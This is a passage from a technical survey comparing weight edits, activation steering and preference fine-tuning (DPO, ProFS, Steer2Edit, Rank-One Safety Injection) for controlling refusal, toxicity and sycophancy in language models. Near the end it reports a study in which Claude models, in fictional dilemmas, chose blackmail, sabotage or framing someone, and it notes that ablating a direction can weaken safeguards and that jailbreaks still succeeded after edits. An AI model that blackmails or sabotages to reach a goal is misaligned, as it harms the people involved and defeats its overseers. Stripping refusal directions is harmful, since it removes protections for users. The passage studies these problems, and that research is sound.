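Setting β = −1 gives ablation, and a positive β strengthens W's existing output along d. Astra's edit against repetition loops corresponds to β = −6 on the chosen columns. If Wx has no component along d, the edit has no effect at any β. So, as *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* notes, amplification can't induce a feature that isn't already present, whereas adding a vector can.

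### When a run-time edit and a weight edit agree

Projecting a direction d out of one matrix's weights has the same effect as projecting it out of that matrix's immediate output, except for rounding. Removing d from the residual stream is harder because many matrices write to it. The stream is a sum, so it has no component along d if none of its terms has one. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists the matrices that need the projection: the token embeddings, any position embeddings, and the output matrices of every attention module and MLP. Any output biases need it too. Editing all of these gives the same model as removing d from the stream after the embeddings and after every module.

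If only some of the weight matrices are edited, the others can add the direction back. Run-time edits have the same problem when they cover only some layers, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* took a direction found at layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers. The behaviour under study fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test items swapped roles.

Editing the token embeddings as well as the MLP weights can erase a concept more thoroughly. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to erase what models know about 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter. After directional ablation of the MLP weights across layers, Llama-3.1-8B still answered 43.8% of four-option questions about the erased concept correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Also editing the embeddings of the concept's own tokens lowered this to 29.1%, and accuracy on the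 general MMLU test was slightly higher than without the extra edit (60.4% against 58.7%).

Suslik and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on a few paragraphs about the concept. Accuracy rose to only 35% with the combined edit, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods that don't change the embeddings. Unlike Harry Potter, sycophancy has no vocabulary of its own, so the embeddings may matter less for it.

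A nonlinear step between the matrix and the edited site also breaks the equivalence. In the earlier example, where a layer rescales (3, 4) to length one, removing the second coordinate before rescaling gives (1, 0), but removing it afterwards gives (0.6, 0). Gemma 2 normalises each module's output and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before adding the result to the stream. This multiplication can reintroduce a component along d even after d has been projected out of the output matrix.

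Adila and colleagues worked out how far steering and small weight changes can substitute for each other in a gated MLP. To a first approximation, shifting the MLP's input has an effect of the same form as changing W_g and W_u. Changing W_d adds the term (ΔW_d)m, where m is the vector of neuron activations, and steering must be applied after the MLP to account for this term.

Whatever site is chosen, steering and weight editing also change different parts of a layer's output, which is its input plus what the MLP adds, x + F(x). Steering that output changes both parts together, while editing the MLP's weights changes only F(x). Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of edit jointly beat the better of the two alone by up to 3.8%.

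### Steer2Edit: few components, each with its own strength

Projecting a direction out of every matrix treats all components alike, including those unrelated to the behaviour. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead use the steering vector to decide which attention heads and neurons to edit and by how much. The method has four steps and needs no gradient training.

1. Collect the model's own replies with and without the behaviour. At the output of every attention module and every MLP, compute the difference of means, v.
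2. Treat each head's part of W_O and each neuron's column of W_d as a component W_i with average input μ_i. Score it by g_i = cos(v, W_iμ_i). A positive score means that the component's average output points towards the behaviour.
3. Convert the scores into strengths, λ_i = sign(g_i) · max(|g_i| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)), where ρ and α are settings that control how strong and how sparse the edit is.
4. Add λ_i v̂k̂ᵀ to each component, where v̂ is v scaled to length one and k̂ is W_iᵀv scaled to length one.

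For example, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.3. Scores of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.35 then become strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.25, which leaves the component that scored 0.2 unchanged.

The factor v̂ confines the change in output to the behaviour's direction. Sun and colleagues chose k̂ so that the edit acts most on the inputs for which the component already contributes most along v. Substituting k̂ into step 4 shows how the method relates to the earlier algebra:

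λ_i v̂k̂ᵀ = (λ_i / ‖W_iᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀW_i

This is amplification with a separate β for each component. β is positive for components that write towards the behaviour and negative for those that write away from it. On average, both changes move the output towards v.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on three behaviours: refusing harmful requests disguised by jailbreak attacks, preferring true answers to false ones on TruthfulQA, and reasoning briefly. They measured utility as average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. At matched utility, they report gains over the best steering baseline of 17.2% for safety, 9.8% for truthfulness and 12.2% for shorter reasoning. The table gives some of the absolute changes.

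| Behaviour and model | Rate before | Rate after | Utility before | Utility after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, Llama-2-7B | 49.9% | 88.2% | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Refusal, Llama-2-70B | 66.6% | 97.0% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3-8B | 40.3% | 53.1% | 65.8% | 62.7% |

The edit reduces the model's utility by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a third. Llama-2-70B solved 48.3% of the school mathematics problems before the edit and 26.9% after it. Ordinary steering gave a worse trade-off between refusals and utility on that model, with 79.4% refusals and a utility of 37.9% at its best setting. The edit also raised the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that Llama-2-7B refused from 60.1% to 66.4%. Steering that raised this share by about as much made the model refuse only 60.5% of harmful requests.

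The edit shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's reasoning but probably also lowered its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by around 25 points. On MATH-500, the edited model used 4,045 tokens per problem, down from 6,675, with accuracy that Sun and colleagues describe as comparable. On GPQA it scored 42.4%, compared with 67.5% for one of their unsuccessful variants, which left reasoning on MATH-500 close to its original length.

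The other variants show which steps matter. Scoring components by a plain dot product instead of a cosine let layers with large activations dominate, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking then reasoned for an average of 21 tokens and answered almost nothing correctly. Dropping the threshold, so that every component received some edit, left Llama-3-8B with 0% on all three utility tests. That model still preferred the true answer 57.95% of the time, more often than the model with the intended edit, so a truthfulness score of this kind should be reported with a utility score.

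Changing k̂ did less harm. Replacing it with the component's average input made the edit act more uniformly, which raised Llama-2-7B's refusals under the stronger attack to 92.2% but lowered its utility to 21.8%. Replacing it with the component's strongest singular direction usually preserved utility but weakened the effect. In Gemma-2-2B, though, this version was arguably better than the full method, because it gained more in utility (49.3% against 44.4%) than it lost in truthfulness (55.3% against 57.0%).

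Some of Steer2Edit's gain over ordinary steering may come from choosing components, which doesn't require a weight edit. A run-time method that scales 100 selected MLP units came much closer to Steer2Edit than whole-layer steering did, with 77.2% refusals and a utility of 30.2% in Llama-2-7B. Steer2Edit also had more settings to tune. Its initial search covers 125 combinations, whereas the standard steering baseline has a single strength setting.

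### Rank-One Safety Injection

Directional ablation can weaken a model's safeguards, and Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, set out to do the reverse. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, takes the difference of means between 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, scales it to length one to get a direction s, and changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

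W ← W + αsw̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the edit adds α(w̄·x) along s, where w̄·x is the average coordinate of the output Wx. In the running example, this average is 2 for the output (1, 2, 3). The edit is meant to push a typical input towards refusal, but w̄·x can be negative, in which case the edit pushes away from refusal. The average coordinate also depends on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, so there is no obvious reason for it to correlate with harmfulness.

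The edit worked in all nine ordinary chat models that Abu Shairah and colleagues tested. The refusal rate on 550 harmful instructions rose from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B and from 95.8% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. No model's MMLU accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. The smallest models lost more helpfulness. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, complied with 98.6% of harmless instructions before the edit and 91.4% after it.

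Installing refusal was harder in the Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. These models barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the way needed to measure the direction s, so Abu Shairah and colleagues added a system prompt asking for refusals while they measured it, then removed the prompt for testing. Refusals in the 3-billion-parameter version rose from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they measured s without the prompt, refusals fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. The edit could make refusal the default only if the model could already refuse under some prompt.

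After the edit, the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model refused all plain harmful instructions, up from 65.8%, but a standard set of jailbreak prompts still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

### Training-free task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. Adding it to the original model tends to install what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it tends to suppress the same thing. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build a substitute from a steering vector, without the fine-tuning. With s as the steering vector scaled to length one and μ as the matrix's average input, the edit is

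W ← W + αsqᵀ, with q = Σ_k sign(μ·v_k) σ_k v_k

The σ_k and v_k come from the singular value decomposition of W. The signs solve the problem with Rank-One Safety Injection, because

q·μ = Σ_k σ_k |μ·v_k|

which can't be negative. A positive α therefore always pushes the average input towards s. The vector q also has the same overall size as W, so α measures the edit relative to the matrix. Perin and colleagues used values between 0.03 and 0.05. If μ is the same for two behaviours, adding their edits is equivalent to adding their steering vectors.

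Steer2Edit, Rank-One Safety Injection and this method all push along one direction, but they differ in how the push varies with the input. The table shows each method applied to the running matrix with strength 1, using (1, 2) as the average input. Only the ratios of the push sizes are comparable across methods, because each method has its own scale.

| Edit | Push on (1, 2) | Push on (1, 0) | Ratio |
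| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Rank-One Safety Injection | 2.00 | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 2.24 | 0.45 | 5.0 |
| Training-free task vector | 4.38 | 0.52 | 8.5 |

Perin and colleagues tested sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 100. To test installation, they added the edit and asked neutral questions. To test removal, they reversed the edit's sign and told the model to be sycophantic in the system prompt. The methods in the last two rows of the next table require fine-tuning. Contrastive weight steering uses the difference in weights between a copy trained towards the behaviour and one trained away from it.

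| Method | Llama, install | Llama, remove | Qwen, install | Qwen, remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 3.6 | 92.1 | 4.4 | 64.7 |
| Steering vector | 63.9 | 53.7 | 90.5 | 10.9 |
| Steer2Edit | 81.4 | 5.3 | 50.4 | 3.7 |
| Training-free task vector | 94.6 | 14.6 | 89.8 | 3.1 |
| Task vector | 89.6 | 32.3 | 60.1 | 10.5 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 87.1 | 24.9 | 91.0 | 5.8 |

The training-free edit is at or near the top in three of the four columns, and it kept MMLU accuracy within 0.2 points of the original throughout. Steer2Edit removed more sycophancy from Llama, but lowered MMLU accuracy by 2.4 to 6.4 points across the four tests. Perin and colleagues chose each method's settings for installing behaviours and then flipped the sign to remove them, so tuning separately for removal might give better results than the removal columns show. Fine-tuning was clearly better at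 installing a malicious persona in Llama, where the ordinary task vector scored 95.6 and the training-free one 63.3.

In the main test, the steering vector acted at one layer and the weight edit at six or more. Perin and colleagues therefore also compared the two at layer 16 alone, over a range of strengths, and the weight edit still gave the better trade-off between behaviour and MMLU accuracy. They attribute this to encoding the intervention in the weights, but adding α(q·x)s to the same output at run time would give exactly the same model. A more likely reason is that the weight edit adds an amount that varies with the input, as in the table of ratios, while the steering vector adds a constant amount.

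The edits also don't isolate one behaviour. Subtracting only the hallucination edit lowered Llama's sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. Subtracting the edits for sycophancy, hallucination and the malicious persona together lowered it to 1.9, but the coherence of the replies fell from 89.5 to 61.1 on the same scale.

Subtracting the sycophancy edit reduced sycophancy much less on three older question sets than in the main test. In these sets, users state their opinions on language research, philosophy or politics. Llama's scores fell from 95.3 to 92.1 on language research, from 91.2 to 88.2 on philosophy and from 83.5 to 75.3 on politics. Qwen's largest drop was 5.4 points, and its politics score didn't fall. Much of the large reduction in the main test may therefore reflect resistance to a system prompt that asks for flattery, rather than a weaker habit of agreeing with users unprompted.

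## Fine-tuning with preference pairs

Fine-tuning also changes the weights permanently, but gradient descent computes the change from examples, so nobody has to measure a direction or choose components first. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for "winner", l for "loser"). If the goal is to train a model not to give in, x could be the helium question followed by the user's objection, y_w a reply that keeps helium as the answer, and y_l a reply that switches to hydrogen.

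### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss from reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older method trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the copy. This KL divergence averages over π's probabilities, whereas the version defined earlier averages over the original model's.

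The best possible π for a reward r has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two answers. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, and the loss for one pair is the negative log-probability of the recorded preference:

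L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

Each log-ratio measures how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a whole reply. Both are zero at the start of training, so the loss is initially log 2, or 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the helium reply by 2 and lowered that of the hydrogen reply by 1. The margin (the quantity inside σ) is then 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss falls to about 0.554.

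The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected replies. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as 2 and −1, although in the first case both replies are less likely than before training. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model produces the preferred reply more often.

A small β lets the model move further from the reference model. If 90% of people prefer the helium reply, the average loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, about 2.2. To reach that margin, the log-ratios must differ by 22 when β = 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β = 0.5.

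The gradient raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of β·σ(−margin). In the example, σ(−margin) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43, while a pair misranked by the same margin would get 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

### Why training changes so many weights

Consider one matrix W with input h. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Wh, a training step of size η changes the matrix by

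ΔW = −η g hᵀ

This is a rank-one edit, like those in the previous section. It changes row i by −η g_i h. For the three-row matrix with h = (1, 2), g = (0, 1, 1) and η = 0.1, the new rows are (1, 0), (−0.1, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.8), and the output changes from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 1.5, 2.5).

In a real model, few entries of g are exactly zero, so nearly every row changes a little. Each token contributes its own g and h, training updates every matrix in every layer, and the updates from thousands of pairs add up. The DPO loss also has no term that favours leaving most rows unchanged.

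Deletion and amplification mostly work with what a model already computes. Fine-tuning can also change which inputs activate a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream, so it can install behaviours the model didn't have. Some of the models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), for example, learned invented facts from synthetic documents, including false advice on baking cakes.

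Preference pairs are a less direct way to add such knowledge, because the loss only compares two given answers. Developers usually sample both answers from the model they are about to train. If the pairs come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as π_ref. The model can then learn new content during this fine-tuning, before DPO makes that content more likely.

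For a single token, DPO looks a lot like steering. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the identity

log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) = h·(e_w − e_l)

where h is now the final hidden state and e_w and e_l are the two tokens' rows in the matrix that scores the next token. The fastest way to widen the gap is to move h along e_w − e_l, which is a fixed direction for a given pair such as "No" and "Yes". Full answers contain many different tokens, though, and the changed weights also produce a different shift for each input.

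### What DPO changes inside a model

An early case study of toxicity suggested that DPO leaves in place the parts of a model that produce unwanted behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 Medium, then looked for neurons whose output columns point along the probe's direction. Many of these columns promote swear words and insults. For DPO, they used 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each pair containing one ordinary continuation and one steered towards toxicity using the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer, without fine-tuning, lowered it to 0.245 at a similar perplexity.

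DPO barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the output columns of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But those neurons were less active, because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that trigger them. Lee and colleagues could restore the toxic behaviour without retraining, and concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

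Most output columns in the earlier layers had changed in the opposite direction to the shift in the stream. These changes can still contribute to the shift because GPT-2's nonlinear function gives inactive neurons a slightly negative activation, which reverses the sign of what they add to the stream. If a neuron's activation is −0.1, moving its column by −0.01 along some direction adds 0.001 along that direction.

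Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agreed that the changes are small and widespread but disputed how much the toxic neurons matter. They set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, copying only those activations should reproduce most of its effect. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1.

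| Model | Original | DPO | Copy 256 most toxic neurons | Copy all helpful changes | Scale 55% of neurons by 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. A neuron with activation m_j and output vector d_j contributes m_j(d_j·w) to toxicity, where w is the probe's direction. Training can therefore reduce toxicity by lowering the activations of neurons whose output vectors point towards w or raising the activations of those whose vectors point away from it. DPO did both, for neurons with negative as well as positive activations.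 Between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons changed in ways that reduced toxicity, and changes in the rest partly cancelled that reduction.

Copying all the helpful changes should beat DPO, because it leaves out the neurons that worked against the reduction. It did so in two models but fell slightly short in Llama and Gemma. Something beyond the average activations of these neurons must therefore matter in Llama and Gemma, and attention is an obvious candidate.

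The last column is more persuasive. Yang and colleagues ranked neurons by how closely their output columns align with the probe, then changed the activations of the top 55% by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. This needs no preference pairs or weight changes, and it matched or beat DPO in all four models. It also kept Llama's perplexity near the original, whereas DPO roughly doubled it. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text than the DPO models' did.

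The two studies agree that DPO leaves the toxic neurons almost unchanged, which is the point that matters most for removal. Yang and colleagues' division of neurons into four groups is less certain, because when they replaced the single probe direction with several toxic directions in GPT-2 Medium, the outputs of many neurons pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

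Fine-tuning can also bring back a behaviour that an earlier weight edit had suppressed, by changing the weights in other ways rather than reversing the edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* fine-tuned models after such an edit and found that the old behaviour could return substantially, even though training restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, and never more than 2%. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but the pattern of those changes was almost unrelated to the original one.

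### ProFS compared with DPO

If DPO mostly shifts activations away from toxicity, a direct edit might do the same job with less data. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, tested this with ProFS, short for Projection Filter for Subspaces:

1. Record each layer's activations for matched toxic and non-toxic sentences, and subtract one from the other. The differences form the rows of a matrix T.
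2. Remove from every row the component along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly encodes common words and punctuation.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of T and keep the top k directions in activation space (two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models).
4. Project these directions out of W_d in the middle and later layers.

Step 2 is essential. Without it, toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the text became nonsense.

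The main comparison gave DPO 2,000 pairs and ProFS 500. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model | Toxicity before | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity before | DPO | ProFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 29.9 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-SFT-7B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
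| GPT-J-6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 14.5 |

ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO in four of the five models, though the gap for OPT was not much larger than the variation between runs. DPO did better on Mistral-SFT, the only model that had already been instruction-tuned. ProFS usually raised perplexity more than DPO did. With GPT-2 Medium, ProFS reduced toxicity substantially using 50 preference pairs, far fewer than DPO needed.

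The result is strong evidence that ProFS needs less data than DPO, but weak evidence that it works better when data are plentiful. Yang and colleagues trained DPO on all 24,576 pairs and measured toxicity with the same type of classifier. Their DPO runs cut toxicity by 61% in GPT-2 Medium and 62% in Mistral-7B, while ProFS cut it by 44% and 28%. This comparison is rough because the two papers' baselines differ somewhat.

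Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels on up to half the pairs barely affected ProFS but made DPO worse, Uppaal and colleagues found. Suppose two pairs both give the difference (0, 2). Swapping the labels on one pair turns its difference into (0, −2). The average then falls from (0, 2) to zero, so a steering vector based on the difference of means would also be zero. ProFS instead uses singular directions, which depend on TᵀT, where the rows of T are the differences. Each difference is multiplied by itself in TᵀT, so the minus sign cancels and the direction stays the same.

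This robustness also limits ProFS, which can remove toxicity but can't install it, because projecting out a direction has the same effect whichever end of it is toxic. Reversing the labels in DPO, by contrast, would train the model towards toxicity.

Uppaal and colleagues also argue that ProFS is a denoised version of a single DPO step. In a simplified model with one weight matrix, the first DPO gradient is an average of terms built from the toxic and non-toxic activations. Averaging reduces noise slowly, while singular value decomposition extracts the shared directions at once. In GPT-2 Medium, the toxic subspace captured more of the actual first-step gradient than of a random matrix, and the share of the gradient it captured grew with the number of preference pairs.

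This suggests that DPO and ProFS are related, but not that they are equivalent. A DPO step adds a small multiple of the gradient to W, while ProFS removes the entire component of W's output in the subspace, whatever its size. The argument also covers only the first of DPO's many steps.

### Weight arithmetic on sycophancy

For sycophancy, the closest comparison between fine-tuning and steering comes from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. Fierro and Roger asked a model simple questions under a system prompt that requested a trait, then under one that requested its opposite. They fine-tuned one copy on each set of answers, leaving out the system prompts. With θ⁺ and θ⁻ for the weights of the two copies and k for the strength, the edit is

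θ ← θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

This method is called contrastive weight steering, and Perin and colleagues also tested it. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels the changes they share, such as a drift towards the style of the training answers. If one copy has moved by s + b and the other by s − b, where s is the shared change, the subtraction leaves 2b.

Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy questions that differed more from the training data than those in earlier steering studies. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of the answer and not just its tone. Fierro and Roger found much the same with models they had trained on arithmetic problems where the user's suggested answer was always right. In the test problems the user was always wrong, so the edit had to correct the models' habit of agreeing.

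Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with only one family of steering vectors, and they measured side effects with narrow multiple-choice tests. Perin and colleagues' later results mostly agree with theirs. In an informal test on moral judgements, a reader of Fierro and Roger's post found that weight steering beat a prompt and five activation methods but lost to eight others.

### When steering can match fine-tuning

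Any fine-tuned model can be imitated exactly by steering if the steering may differ for every input: one only has to add the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. Computing that difference normally requires running the fine-tuned model, which defeats the purpose. In their March 2026 paper, Adila and colleagues asked whether a simple function of the current activation could replace it:

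h ← h + W_2 φ(W_1 h)

W_1 compresses the activation to a few numbers, eight in the main tests, and W_2 expands them. In most tests φ is the identity, which makes the added vector a linear function of h. Adila and colleagues trained such an adapter at the end of every layer, where it acts on the whole residual stream. The size of the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% that of the layer's output, so steering the MLP alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes.

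On six reasoning benchmarks, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, with at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters. Even a single vector per layer, fixed after training, came within 1.7 to 4.7 points. The fixed vectors fell furthest short with Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a test with long nested lists of operations. The model scored 65.3% with the fixed vectors, 74.0% with the adapters and 77.1% with full fine-tuning.

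A one-number example shows why neither approach can always replace the other. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Inputs of 2 and −2 then give outputs of 4 and −2.

| Target | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 | Scale the whole output (steering) | Scale F only (changing W_d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + 3F(x) | 8 | −2 | Impossible | Triple F |
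| 2x + 2F(x) | 8 | −4 | Double the output | Impossible |

In practice, an activation has thousands of coordinates, so x and F(x) often lie along different directions and steering can partly separate them. The analysis also assumes small changes, and the tests measured accuracy on tasks, not habits such as sycophancy. The adapters also need gradient training, so their success is weak evidence about vectors computed as a difference of means.

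The choice of loss is separate from the choice of what to train. *Why Steering Works* used a DPO-style loss to train several kinds of intervention in Gemma-2-9B, including a steering vector. The paper's own objective balanced the target behaviour against utility better than the DPO-style loss did.

### How far a fine-tuned behaviour generalises

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can change its activations on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, trained for example to assert a false fact, give risky financial advice or express a love of cats. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the activation differences at each of the first five tokens. Adding these averages to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even in reply to unrelated requests.

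An AI agent that saw this evidence and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. Without the evidence, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. Narrow fine-tuning therefore seems to add something close to a constant steering vector, active whether or not the training topic comes up.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To test this, they calculated the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's component in that direction with the original model's. Predictions of the training data got worse in all three models they tested, while predictions of unrelated text improved in two.

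Adding unrelated text to the training data, even a tenth as much as the narrow data, weakened the traces considerably. In Llama-3.2-1B, it also made the training less effective at instilling the false facts. Broad chat training left few traces or none, so narrowly trained models may be a poor guide to how ordinary fine-tuning works.

The opposite problem is a behaviour that appears only in situations like the training examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

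Fine-tuning on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with answers in which the model behaves well, reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Using answers that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a developer who looked only at the test score would have overestimated the improvement.

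A dataset with about a tenth as many tokens did equally well on the dilemmas and better on the audits. Its examples show the model advising a user who faces an ethical problem, so they look quite unlike the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it.

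These experiments used example answers instead of preference pairs, and blackmail is very different from flattery, but the results suggest a risk for the helium example. If every pair in a DPO dataset contains the objection "Are you sure?", the model may learn to keep its answer when it sees that phrase but still give in to a confident opposing opinion. The dataset should also include pairs in which the user's correction is right, or the model may learn to ignore all objections.

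Kutasov and colleagues found this kind of narrow improvement in a released model. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in that test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Earlier training can also change the result of fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on.

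## What each method can attribute to specific components

All of these methods can change a model's behaviour, but a successful edit doesn't necessarily show which parts of the model cause that behaviour. A claim about causes, or attribution, also needs a precise meaning, because people often run together four different claims about a component such as a neuron or an attention head:

- It is active during the behaviour. Its output differs between replies in which the model gives in and replies in which it holds firm.
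- It is necessary. The behaviour disappears without it.
- It is sufficient. Its output can bring about the behaviour in a run where the behaviour would otherwise be absent.
- It stores something the behaviour depends on, such as a fact that the model has to recall.

Suppose two neurons have activations m₁ and m₂, and a model gives in to an objection whenever m₁ + m₂ exceeds a threshold. The objection sets both activations to 1. If the threshold is 0.5, either neuron is sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. If the threshold is 1.5, both are necessary. The activations are the same in both cases, so recording them can't distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

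A component whose activity predicts a behaviour may not cause that behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, probes on the MLP outputs could detect sycophantic replies, but steering those outputs didn't reduce sycophancy.

### The claims each method can support

| Method | What it can show | Main comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row ablation | The deleted rows are necessary | Random rows from the same layers, matched in number and norm |
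| Activation steering | A direction at a given layer is sufficient | Random directions of the same length |
| Representation edit | A direction is necessary (if the edit removes it) or sufficient (if the edit adds it) | The same edit along random directions, and on random components |
| DPO | Nothing about particular components without further tests | A copy trained on neutral pairs |

Every method also needs to be tested on held-out prompts and on a second behaviour, to show whether the edit affects the target behaviour more than others. None of the methods can establish on its own that a specific component stores the behaviour.

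Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it. For example, a vector derived from word embeddings made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese, but this didn't identify the components that usually select the language. Representation edits can be more specific if they target chosen components. Steer2Edit, however, chooses components by how closely their average output aligns with the steering vector, which measures activity. It then edits them all together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one component.

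DPO gives the least information about components because it changes nearly every weight. Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B against sycophancy on 1,000 preference pairs, and trained control copies on neutral pairs. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Yet a probe trained on sycophancy prompts still detected false statements about as well as before. Its chance of ranking a randomly chosen false statement above a true one changed by less than 0.026.

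A larger comparison gave a similar result. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer fine-tuning, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5%, compared with 39% for the older model. Pandey ranked the heads of each model by how much their output changed between true and false claims, once for claims a user believed and once for isolated statements. The two rankings shared 57 of their top 72 heads in the older model and 51 in the newer one. Fine-tuning can therefore greatly change a behaviour while leaving the signal it might act on largely in place.

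### From a deletion to an explanation

Row ablation often leads to a stronger conclusion:

1. Deleting these rows removed the behaviour.
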